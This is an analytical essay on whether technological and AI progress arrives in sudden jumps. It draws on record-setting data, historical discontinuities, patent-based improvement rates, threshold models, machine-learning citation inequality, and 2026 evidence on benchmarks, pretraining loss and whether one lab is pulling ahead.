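Citations, patent values and disruption scores are indirect evidence about performance. For many technologies, researchers have measured performance itself, such as how fast people can cross an ocean or how often a program mislabels a photograph. These measurements show directly whether progress comes in jumps, and researchers can use them to check how much papers and patents reveal.

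### When records fall

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, assembled 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine domains. The tasks included finding materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, producing more accurate protein structures, competing in programming contests, going faster in Formula 1, and improving a wheel, which volunteers did in turns. The AI data covered 10,439 algorithms for 385 tasks.

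An attempt sets a record if it beats every earlier attempt at the same task. If xₙ is the performance of the nth attempt, then

sₙ = 1 if xₙ > max(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), and otherwise sₙ = 0

The first attempt counts automatically. With scores of 50, 40, 52, 51 and 60, the first, third and fifth attempts set records.

Yin and Wang found the same three regularities in all nine domains. Records came in bursts, separated by long gaps in which every attempt failed. The waiting times between records had roughly a power-law tail with an index between 1 and 2, so most attempts fell within a few very long gaps.

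Records also became rarer as attempts accumulated, but not as quickly as they would by luck alone. If attempts were random draws from an unchanging distribution, the nth would have a 1/n chance of being the best so far. That gives about 7.5 records in 1,000 attempts and only 9.8 in 10,000. The data lie between this slow growth and the tenfold increase expected if every attempt had the same chance of setting a record.

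Finally, the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one tended to take. One can therefore make a fair guess about a task's near future from its recent history. The distant future is much harder to predict, because early luck tends to persist, and the number of records varied far more between similar tasks than it would if records occurred independently.

### Fresh starts and refinements

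Yin and Wang explain these patterns with a model in which a solution has many components, each with a quality between 0 and 1. Performance is a weighted sum of these qualities. With a fixed probability, an innovator makes a fresh start and draws a new random quality for every component. Otherwise the innovator takes the best solution so far and tries random new versions of one component until one beats the old version. The innovator then moves on to the next component.

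Refinements alone are enough to produce bursts. Suppose the present version of a component is better than a share x of all possible versions. The chance that w attempts to improve it all fail is then x^w. Since x is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the overall chance is

∫₀¹ x^w dx = 1/(w + 1)

Half of all components improve at the first attempt, but one in 101 still hasn't improved after 100 attempts. Each failure also makes it more likely that the component is already good. After w failures, the next attempt has only a 1/(w + 2) chance of success, so a long wait is usually followed by a longer one.

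In the full model, the number of records after n attempts grows roughly in proportion to n/ln n. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts therefore multiplies the number of records by 7.5, compared with 1.3 under pure luck and 10 if each attempt has a constant chance of setting a record. But lasting differences between tasks could produce some of the same patterns, just as lasting differences between papers can look like cumulative advantage. If some tasks are harder than others, the gaps between their records will be longer in both the past and the future.

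These regularities describe only when records are set, not how large each one is. If the last score in the example were 6,000 instead of 60, the same three attempts would set records. A burst of ten records may therefore improve performance less than a single record after a long gap. The regularities also don't show how common fresh starts are, because the model's main predictions are the same whether fresh starts are frequent or rare, as long as some attempts are refinements. Yin and Wang simply assume that fresh starts vary more in performance than refinements do.

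The AI data are also limited to about 27 algorithms per task, and they probably leave out many failed attempts because researchers seldom publish a method that performs badly.

Another result in the study is more relevant to whether one team could pull ahead. In data-science contests where contestants couldn't see one another's solutions, the current record holder kept setting records at a nearly constant rate. Everyone else's rate fell about tenfold each time the number of attempts rose tenfold. Yin and Wang attribute the gap to access, because only the record holder could refine the best solution. Skill may also explain some of the gap, since record holders are probably among the best contestants.

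Contests that changed their rules provide a better comparison. In a series of programming contests, participants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see the leading solution as when they couldn't. Many of the extra records may have been tiny changes to someone else's program, but the result still supports the earlier point that AI improvements spread partly because laboratories published their methods. If laboratories stop publishing, the leader may find it easier to stay ahead.

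### Ten events worth more than a century

To find out how large jumps can be, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its staff expanded until 2020, looked for sudden advances in the history of technology. The size of a jump is the number of years by which it came ahead of the earlier trend:

jump = (new value − last value) / (earlier progress per year) − years since the last value

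For example, suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new device now brings it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. When a measure had been growing by a steady percentage, the researchers did the same calculation using its logarithm.

They examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of more than ten years, including 39 of more than a century. In many cases the earlier trend was too short or noisy to show what should have come next. After setting those cases aside, they were left with 14 jumps of more than a century, which ten events had caused across 12 trends.

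| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
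| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

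On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were clear jumps of this size, and they accounted for 14% of the trend's progress. Citations are about as concentrated, with the top 1.4% of papers receiving 14–15% of the total under the typical lognormal. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the data points mostly cover record results rather than all advances, and the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

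### Which jumps the search was likely to find

AI Impacts admits this selection problem and describes its figures as at most a "loose upper bound" on how common such jumps are in similar trends. Some of the series were short, so the researchers may also have missed jumps outside the period covered. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, adds that much of the data is unreliable and that deciding which trends were clear required many personal judgments. She expected a full recheck to change the list of ten events by no more than three entries.

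The size of a jump is less certain than its existence, because it depends on how one extends the earlier trend. By Grace's rounded figures, explosive power per unit of weight rose from 0.5 to 2 times that of TNT over about a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons raised it to 4,500 times. If the earlier growth was a steady percentage each year, that jump equals about 5,600 years of progress, in the same range as AI Impacts' estimate. It equals 3 million years if the growth was a steady amount each year. The estimate for the *Great Eastern* falls from 400 years to between 11 and 13 if one assumes that ship sizes were already following an accelerating curve, which seems to fit the Royal Navy's ships better.

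The choice of measure is just as important. AI Impacts based its measure of the first transatlantic telegraph on a 140-character message, but the telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same amount of destruction. In general, jumps were most common in features that were seldom buyers' main concern, such as a ship's size. These features had 4.6 jumps of more than ten years per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Large jumps may therefore be less common in abilities that many competitors are trying hard to improve.

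The study also shows that the more influential of two discoveries can easily be the one that improves performance less. In 1986, physicists discovered a ceramic that became superconducting at around 30 kelvin, near the limit that theory seemed to allow. The discovery won a Nobel Prize and started a rush to test similar materials, but it was only 26 years ahead of the temperature trend. The 140-year jump came a year later, from a material that others found by following up on the discovery. Citations might correctly identify the 1986 paper as the more influential one, even though it made the smaller jump.

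Something similar may have happened in AI. AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, helped persuade the field to adopt deep learning, and its paper is among the most cited in computer science. But AlexNet's error rate was only a few years ahead of the previous trend, which covered just two years. Chess performance, the only other AI trend in the study, never jumped more than ten years ahead of its trend either.

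Less famous advances often came shortly before a famous one and made its jump in performance smaller. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, gives the example of the laser, invented in 1960. Scientists had already developed argon flashes, which were far brighter than earlier lamps, during the Manhattan Project. A historian who compared the laser only with ordinary lamps would also credit it with the gains in brightness from argon flashes.

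A jump can also be the start of faster progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. The years after a jump may therefore matter more to a forecaster than the jump itself. However, she made this comparison quickly and warned others to check it before relying on it.

### Estimating improvement from patents

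Nobody has recorded the performance of most technologies for long enough to look for jumps. Christopher Magee, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his colleagues have tried to estimate how fast such technologies improve by using their patents. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, began with 28 technologies whose performance was known. In each, performance q had grown roughly exponentially:

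q = q₀ × e^(k(t − t₀))

The improvement rate, k, ranged from 0.03 to 0.65. Performance doubles every 23 years at the lowest rate and about every 13 months at the highest.

Benson and Magee collected the patents for each technology by looking for overlaps between the American and international classification systems. They compared ten properties of the patents with k, the technology's rate of improvement. The number of patents had no reliable relation to k. The best predictor was the average number of citations the patents received within three years, which had a correlation of 0.76 with k. The proportion of patents with more than 20 citations had a correlation of only 0.38.

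That last figure does not establish that a few outstanding inventions contribute little to progress, because a technology can have many patents with more than 20 citations if its patents are cited often in general. Across the 28 technologies, the proportion of patents above that threshold had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of citations. To test Hanson's idea, researchers would have to compare technologies with similar averages but different degrees of inequality.

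A formula that combined early citations with the average publication date of the patents accounted for 64% of the variation in k. The two best single predictors also worked when Benson and Magee used only patents from up to 12 years earlier. But the typical error in predicted k is about 0.10 in either direction, so a technology predicted to improve tenfold in a decade (k = 0.23) could easily improve anywhere from fourfold to 27-fold. Part of this error comes from the performance data, and Benson and Magee estimate that even a perfect theory would account for only 80–84% of the variation.

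Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, found a predictor they considered more reliable. It measures how central the patents that a technology's own patents cite are in the whole network of US patents (roughly, how many chains of citations run through them). They tested predictors on 30 technologies by repeatedly leaving some out and predicting their improvement rates from the others. Centrality accounted for 64% of the variation in those rates.

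Singh, Triulzi and Magee then sorted nearly all US patents into 1,757 technologies and estimated an improvement rate for each, as MIT News reported in 2021. Only about 30 had performance data good enough to check the estimates, and these were not a random sample. According to *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, the group had searched for long series of measurements in as many technologies as it could find, which leaves out any technology that nobody had measured for long.

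This is a particular problem for AI. In *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*, Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024) used centrality to estimate how fast different branches of AI were improving, because they saw no precise way to compare the performance of different AI methods. So they also had no direct measurements to test their estimates against.

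Even a perfect estimate of k would reveal little about jumps, because k is an average. Suppose researchers measure two technologies once a year for ten years. The first improves by the same percentage each year and ends up 7.9 times as good as it began. The second doesn't improve over the first five measurements, is 4.6 times as good at the sixth, and then stays the same. An exponential curve fitted to either series gives a k of 0.23.

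A high k can, however, produce a sudden change in which technology people use. Suppose a new technology with a k of 0.65 starts out a hundred times worse than an old one with a k of 0.03. It catches up in about seven and a half years. For most of that time few buyers would want it, but it goes from half as good as the old technology to twice as good in just over two years. Benson and Magee think many apparent breakthroughs happen this way, when a technology takes over a market after decades of steady improvement. Patents might give some warning of such a takeover, since it depends on the average rate of improvement.

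### Ten parts and a threshold

Performance can jump even if no single advance is large. The first atomic bomb is the usual example. In a chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which split m further atoms on average. If m is less than 1, the reaction dies out after a total of

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

atoms for every one that splits at the start. That is 10 atoms if m is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. If m is above 1, the number grows with every round until the bomb blows itself apart. With m equal to 2, the 80th doubling splits about 10²⁴ atoms, roughly as many as there are in half a kilogram of uranium, less than a millionth of a second after the start.

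The Manhattan Project's scientists could make much progress before 1945 without producing any nuclear explosion. Grace notes that other things may have contributed to the size of the jump. Nuclear energy was newly discovered and much more concentrated than chemical energy. The project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and by the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one.

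A simpler example separates the threshold from these other causes. Suppose a machine has ten parts, and engineers invent one part a year. The table shows its performance, out of 100, under three assumptions about how the parts work together.

| Parts invented | Each part adds 10 points | Each missing part halves performance | All ten parts are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 3 | 0 |
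| 8 | 80 | 25 | 0 |
| 9 | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If all ten parts are necessary, the whole gain comes in the tenth year. The tenth part needn't be more ingenious than the others, because any of them would have caused the jump if it had come last. The ten papers describing the parts might receive the same number of citations even though all the progress came at once, so equal citations don't imply smooth progress. Rice raised this case in *Lumpiness*.

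How far the jump puts one team ahead depends on how many parts it has kept secret. If the first nine parts are public, every rival needs only one more and should catch up in about a year. If the leading team has kept five parts secret, a rival that can invent only one a year needs five years. A team that keeps small advances secret could therefore gain the long lead that Yudkowsky expected from a large one.

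In practice, parts rarely go straight from useless to perfect. If the machine's performance is 100 times the product of the qualities of its parts, and each part has a quality of 0.6 when the last one first works, the result is

100 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6

out of 100. Raising the quality of every part to 0.8 brings performance to about 11, and raising it to 0.9 brings it to 35. Performance therefore starts very low and then rises quickly.

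This fits the pattern Korzekwa found in the history of technology, where the first version of an invention is nearly always very poor but soon improves. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first transatlantic telegraph failed after three weeks. The atomic bomb is the clearest exception he knows of. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly and had very little uranium or plutonium to spare, so its engineers solved many practical problems before the first test. A rich, secretive and hurried AI project might do the same, but Korzekwa's examples suggest this would be unusual. He estimated a 50% chance that at least one of the patterns he proposed was mostly wrong.

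A threshold in one measure can also hold back progress in another. Airplanes got faster for 16 years before one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic nonstop, and until then their speed didn't count toward the record for crossing it. The first to make the crossing, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners. If the Wright brothers' first airplane had been able to fly that far in 1903, its top speed of 30 miles an hour would have put it only about six years ahead of ships.

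Missiles produced an even clearer jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The last plane to cause a jump of more than ten years on this measure crossed at 288 knots in 1945. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump from missiles. Measurements of the parts may therefore give the best warning of a jump, even while the final result shows no progress.

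### When small advances smooth out a large one

Hanson draws the opposite conclusion from inventions' dependence on one another. He told AI Impacts in an interview that a big idea usually needs many small matching ideas before it works well, and that this smooths overall progress. He recalled a graph of the best locomotive available in each year since about 1800. It wasn't perfectly smooth, but the largest jumps made up only a small part of the total improvement.

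Suppose a new idea could eventually improve performance by 100 points, but only with the help of 20 smaller inventions that each add five points. If engineers produce two of these inventions a year, performance rises by ten points a year for ten years. The performance curve has no jump, even though the idea is very large. The transformer partly fits this description, since its advantage over the older LSTM design grew as laboratories used more computing power.

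But if the 20 smaller inventions already exist when the large idea arrives, all 100 points come at once. Hanson's argument therefore works best when the complements come after the large idea. In transatlantic flight they came before it, since airplanes were already fast when engineers solved the problem of range. The same could be true of a new AI method that runs on existing chips, uses existing data and fits into existing products.

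Sudden jumps are also more likely when an incomplete version of a technology is useless. A locomotive with a poor boiler still pulls a train, so each improvement to the boiler, wheels or valves makes it faster or reduces its fuel consumption. But a bomb with slightly too little uranium to sustain a chain reaction produces no nuclear explosion. Hanson's reply is therefore strong for machines like the locomotive and weak for those like the bomb.

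Interdependent parts don't always create a threshold. In many machines, changing one part requires changing others, which slows improvement. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) describes models in which the improvement rate, k, is inversely proportional to the strength of these interactions. Doubling their strength halves k, but performance still grows exponentially. The threshold argument holds only if the machine is nearly useless until the last part is in place.

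A general ability combines many tasks, so it can improve fairly smoothly even if performance on each task jumps. Suppose an AI system's overall score is the number of tasks it can do out of 100, and it crosses the threshold for each task at an independent random time over ten years. The system will usually gain between 7 and 13 tasks a year. But if all 100 tasks depend on the same missing part, it could gain all of them at once.

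Hanson expects performance to improve smoothly, because he thinks intelligence consists mostly of many tools, each useful for a limited range of problems. The sudden jump in Yudkowsky's scenario is more plausible if one missing ability is holding back progress on many tasks. Researchers can test this directly by adding one component to an AI system and checking how many unrelated tasks improve. Citation counts can't replace this test, because a paper on a component that every task needs may be cited no more than a paper on a component that only one task needs.

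## What publications and patents can still show about AI advances

Hanson's test for unusually unequal citations in machine learning needs only published papers. A commenter on his blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that companies may keep their largest advances secret. Hanson replied that people who call recent AI progress lumpy point to published results, so anyone can check the claim against those results. Eight years later, nobody seems to have run the whole test, but several studies have measured how unequal citations are in computer science and at AI conferences.

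### How unequal machine learning citations are

Most of these studies report the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and close to 1 if a single paper has them all. For a lognormal distribution it depends only on σ:

G = 2Φ(σ/√2) − 1

The usual σ of 1.14 gives a Gini of 0.58, the same as the average that Chatterjee and colleagues found for papers in individual journals.

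*Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) covers citations to 60,406 papers from seven leading AI and language processing conferences between 2014 and 2024. The Gini coefficient was between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the conference and year. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, was often among the most unequal. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 7.2 million computer science papers, reports that the Gini rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017, the year the transformer was introduced.

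The last two columns below follow from the formula if citations are lognormal.

| Papers | Gini | Implied σ | Implied share of top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual journals (Chatterjee and colleagues) | 0.58 | 1.14 | 12% |
| Individual institutions (Chatterjee and colleagues) | 0.66 | 1.35 | 16% |
| Computer science up to 2017 (Lu and colleagues) | 0.60 | 1.19 | 13% |
| Computer science, later peak (Lu and colleagues) | 0.69 | 1.44 | 19% |
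| AI conferences, lowest (Ma and colleagues) | 0.6 | 1.19 | 13% |
| AI conferences, highest (Ma and colleagues) | 0.8 | 1.81 | 30% |

In the original study of 14 fields, σ ranged from 1.0 to 1.34. The AI conferences where citations are spread most evenly fall within that range, but the most unequal are well above it. The top 1% of papers at the most unequal conferences would hold about two and a half times the usual share of citations, which is close to the result that would have counted against Hanson.

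It is still weak evidence against him, because Ma and colleagues did not fit a curve or compare AI with other fields, and the seven conferences do not make up the whole field. ACL, the leading conference on language processing, accepted only about a fifth of submissions in 2024. Adding the rejected papers, many of which appear elsewhere, would probably make citations more unequal.

Computer science also had very unequal citations long before the current boom. *The skewness of computer science* (2009) found a Gini of 0.73 for journal papers and 0.88 for conference papers. Uncited papers could explain much of this. If a share u of papers has no citations and the Gini among the rest is G, the overall Gini is

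u + (1 − u) × G

When two-thirds of papers are uncited and the others have the usual Gini coefficient of 0.58, the coefficient for all papers is 0.86. Uncited papers probably affect the coefficient less at the AI conferences, where fewer than 4% of papers from the whole decade had no citations.

Citation distributions in other parts of computing look ordinary. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) examined ten computer science conferences, including ones on chip design, operating systems and mobile networks. At each, the less-cited half of the papers received between 9% and 17% of citations, compared with 13% under the usual lognormal distribution.

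AI's growth could explain why its citation pattern is different. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025, and Chu and Evans found that citations become more concentrated as any field grows. In electrical engineering, that effect was large enough to produce a rise in concentration like the one in computer science. Lu and colleagues instead think the transformer drew researchers' attention towards a narrower set of ideas.

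### How to run the test properly

A proper test would take every machine learning paper that first appeared in a given year, including those no leading conference accepted, and count its citations over its first five years. Mixing papers from different years exaggerates the inequality in citations. Papers from 2014 to 2024 at ICLR, another machine learning conference, averaged 230 citations, 6.6 times the median of 35. Under the usual lognormal, the average would be 1.9 times the median. But the 2014 papers had gathered citations for about a decade, and the 2024 papers for only about a year.

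Dividing each citation count by the average for its field and year would correct for the larger number of citations in a growing field, but not for the concentration that Chu and Evans found. The comparison should therefore include fields that grew about as fast and as large as machine learning, perhaps genomics, as well as slower-growing ones such as mathematics. If citations were distributed more unequally in machine learning than in genomics at the same size and growth rate, growth alone would not explain the difference.

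For each field, researchers should report σ, the tail index, and the shares of citations going to the top 0.1%, 1% and 10% of papers, with and without uncited papers. *Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions* (2016) uses such shares alongside the Gini coefficient. Chance would hardly affect the estimate of σ in a large group of papers. For n papers drawn from a lognormal distribution, the standard error is about σ/√(2n), which is 0.008 for 10,000 papers with the usual σ.

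Even a clear result would show only how influential new methods were, so the study should also record how far each one beat the best earlier performance on the same task. Yin and Wang's data on 385 AI tasks would be a good starting point.

### The transformer as a test case

*Attention Is All You Need*, a June 2017 paper from Google, introduced the transformer and has well over 100,000 citations. That is at least 4% of all citations to the 18,701 NeurIPS papers that Ma and colleagues studied, and nearly 800 times the average. If citations followed the usual lognormal distribution, the most-cited paper in a group of that size would have only about 45 times the average.

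The transformer's measured gain in 2017 was much less dramatic. Researchers tested it on translation using BLEU, which scores a program's translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with human ones. The transformer scored 28.4 from English to German, compared with 26.4 for the best earlier system and 20.7 for the best system in 2014. Scores had therefore been rising by about 1.9 points a year, and the transformer was roughly one year ahead of the trend. From English to French, it beat the best earlier system by only about half a point.

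The saving in computing power was larger. A smaller version of the transformer beat the earlier English–German record with about 1/23 of the calculations, although this figure overstates the saving because the earlier system combined several models.

Most of the later gains also required data and scale, since the transformer's advantage grows with computing power. Training the larger translation model in the 2017 paper took about 2 × 10¹⁹ calculations. Language models in 2026 can take around 10²⁶, several million times as many, and they learn from far more text. The paper's citations therefore partly reflect what other people later achieved by making transformers larger.

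Other papers from that time are also highly cited. *Beyond Content* (2025) reports that papers from 2017 have the most citations of any year at both NeurIPS and ICML, another machine learning conference, even though older papers have had more time to collect them. It interprets this as a sign of breakthroughs. The transformer paper can't explain the peak at ICML because it appeared at NeurIPS. But many researchers entered the field after 2017, so papers from that year may have had more potential readers while they were still new.

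The patent record would have provided little early evidence of the transformer's importance. Google filed its first application in May 2017 and received a US patent in October 2019. By then OpenAI, which later created ChatGPT, had built two generations of language models on the transformer. Google receives dozens of patents in a typical week, and the method of Kogan and colleagues, which uses share prices, would have assigned this one the same value as every other patent Google received that day. Much of the transformer's economic value also went to companies that didn't own the patent.

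### What now distorts the record

Growth in the number of papers makes recent advances look more influential than older ones. ACL received 692 long papers in 2015 and 4,407 in 2024. If 10% of submissions cited a certain method in both years, its citations from those submissions would rise from 69 to 441 a year without any change in its importance. Ma and colleagues compared growth in citations with growth in papers by taking the ratio of the two. They report that citations are falling behind, but some of their values are negative, which is impossible for a ratio of two positive numbers, so this finding needs checking.

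Using AI is also associated with more citations in other sciences. *Artificial Intelligence Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that natural-science papers that used AI received 98.7% more citations a year than those that did not. AI may not have caused the whole difference, because the papers that used it also appeared more often in highly cited journals.

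Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, so the extra citations can't have changed the overall inequality in those sciences much. They matter more for papers that introduce AI methods, since a biologist who classifies cells with a neural network will often cite the paper that introduced it. Such citations are evidence that the method is useful, but they don't show how much better it is than the one it replaced.

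Language models may give famous papers a further advantage. Liu and colleagues found that the models tend to suggest highly cited works. A model without a search tool also can't suggest papers that appeared after its training, so researchers who rely on one may be slower to cite new advances.

Secrecy is a more serious problem, because nobody can cite a method they have never seen. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, revealed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ calculations to train. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) reports that outsiders had assumed much more. They could see how well the models performed, so if they overestimated the computing power, they probably underestimated how much Anthropic had improved its methods. Hanson's reply about published results was reasonable in 2018, when DeepMind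 had described the main example, AlphaGo Zero, in a paper, but it is much weaker now.

The number of AI patents depends heavily on national policy and company strategy. The UN's World Intellectual Property Organization counted about 38,000 inventions in generative AI from China between 2014 and 2023, and about 6,300 from the United States. The Chinese insurance company Ping An had more than three times as many as Google's parent company, but its AI was not correspondingly more advanced. Local governments in China long subsidized patent applications. In the United States, a 2014 Supreme Court decision made software harder to patent if it merely carries out an abstract idea. A laboratory that relies on secrecy may apply for few patents even if its advances are large.

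Publications can still show which published ideas spread. Lu and colleagues counted a noun as a new idea once it had appeared in at least ten papers a year for two consecutive years. The share of new ideas rose after the AlexNet breakthrough in 2012 and again after the transformer, but the inequality of attention, which they measured from the keywords in abstracts, did not change after AlexNet. They also found that 54% of 918,862 moves by researchers between areas of computer science ended in AI.

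### Benchmarks and loss in 2026

Some measures of AI performance rose sharply within months in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, the best models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% in September. That model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% in November.

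These scores come from ARC Prize's standard setup, the software that connects a model to the puzzles and lets it keep notes. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own setup (Constantin 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*), and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with an adapted setup (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Changing the setup added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's score, about five times the newer model's gain on the standard one. ARC-AGI-3 also had no earlier trend, so AI Impacts' method can't convert the rise into years of progress.

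OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss go back further. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. Lowering the loss by 0.1 raises the typical value of p by about a tenth. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the figures and proposed the loss as a shared measure for comparing laboratories and setting safety standards.

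The evaluation organization METR analyzed these figures for 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the new rate held until November, OpenAI made as much progress in those nine months as it would have made in 5.3 years at the old rate. That would put it about four and a half years ahead of the earlier trend, less than half the ten years that AI Impacts required for a jump.

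The earlier trend may have been unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, solved the problem, and then benefited from two years of research at once. If so, the sudden improvement came from many delayed advances. The philosopher Toby Ord instead suspects a flaw in the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

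Kaplan (2026) objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. He compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
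| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models gained 22 points with almost no change in loss, so someone who followed only the loss would have missed the improvement. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable. Kaplan also objects to Pachocki's proposal that laboratories agree on limits for the loss, because a laboratory could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Limits on pretraining might also lead laboratories to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behavior.

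No available citation or patent data show the changes of 2026. Ma and colleagues studied papers up to 2024, and Lu and colleagues studied papers up to 2025. If a laboratory first applied for a patent on one of the new training methods in February 2026, the application could stay secret until August 2027.

An earlier acceleration is a fairer test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* examined four measures of AI capability and found that progress on three of them sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models arrived in 2024. Lu and colleagues covered that year but report only one break in citation inequality, in 2017. The newest papers had little time to gather citations, so a 2024 break may still appear, but too late to be useful for a forecast.

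### Whether one team is pulling ahead

So far, faster progress has not given one company a lasting lead. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong commenter looks at the capability trends of OpenAI and Anthropic separately and argues that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, which put it ahead, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, which let it catch up and take the lead. If both accelerations came from large-scale reinforcement learning, as the commenter suspects, a major advance took about a year to spread from one leading laboratory to another.

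The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind either. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached an open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several leading open-weight models since 2024 had been between 71 and 130 days behind at release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind. These figures show no sign of a steadily growing lead for closed models.

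Small teams can also do well on particular tasks. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, using an open-source system that works offline. However, a system built for one competition may be much less capable on other tasks.

Public models can't settle the question, because the leading laboratories also have private ones, as Raschka warns. The lead in ability is

lead = gap between public releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

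where each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. If the leader waited four months before releasing its model and the follower released its own at once, a public gap of three months would mean a lead of seven. This possibility is realistic. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the data that Kaplan published, describes three internal Anthropic models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

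A steady gap in time can hide a growing gap in performance. If everyone starts progressing twice as fast, a team that is still three months behind is twice as far behind in performance. Rivals may also depend on public releases to keep up, since they can study the leader's models and train their own on those models' answers. A laboratory that stopped releasing its best models might therefore extend its lead, and outsiders would no longer be able to measure it.

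To measure the lead, outsiders would need dated test results for every leading laboratory's internal models. Kaplan proposes that laboratories report how capable their models are after all training and how much AI is speeding up their own research. Auditors inside the companies would check the figures.
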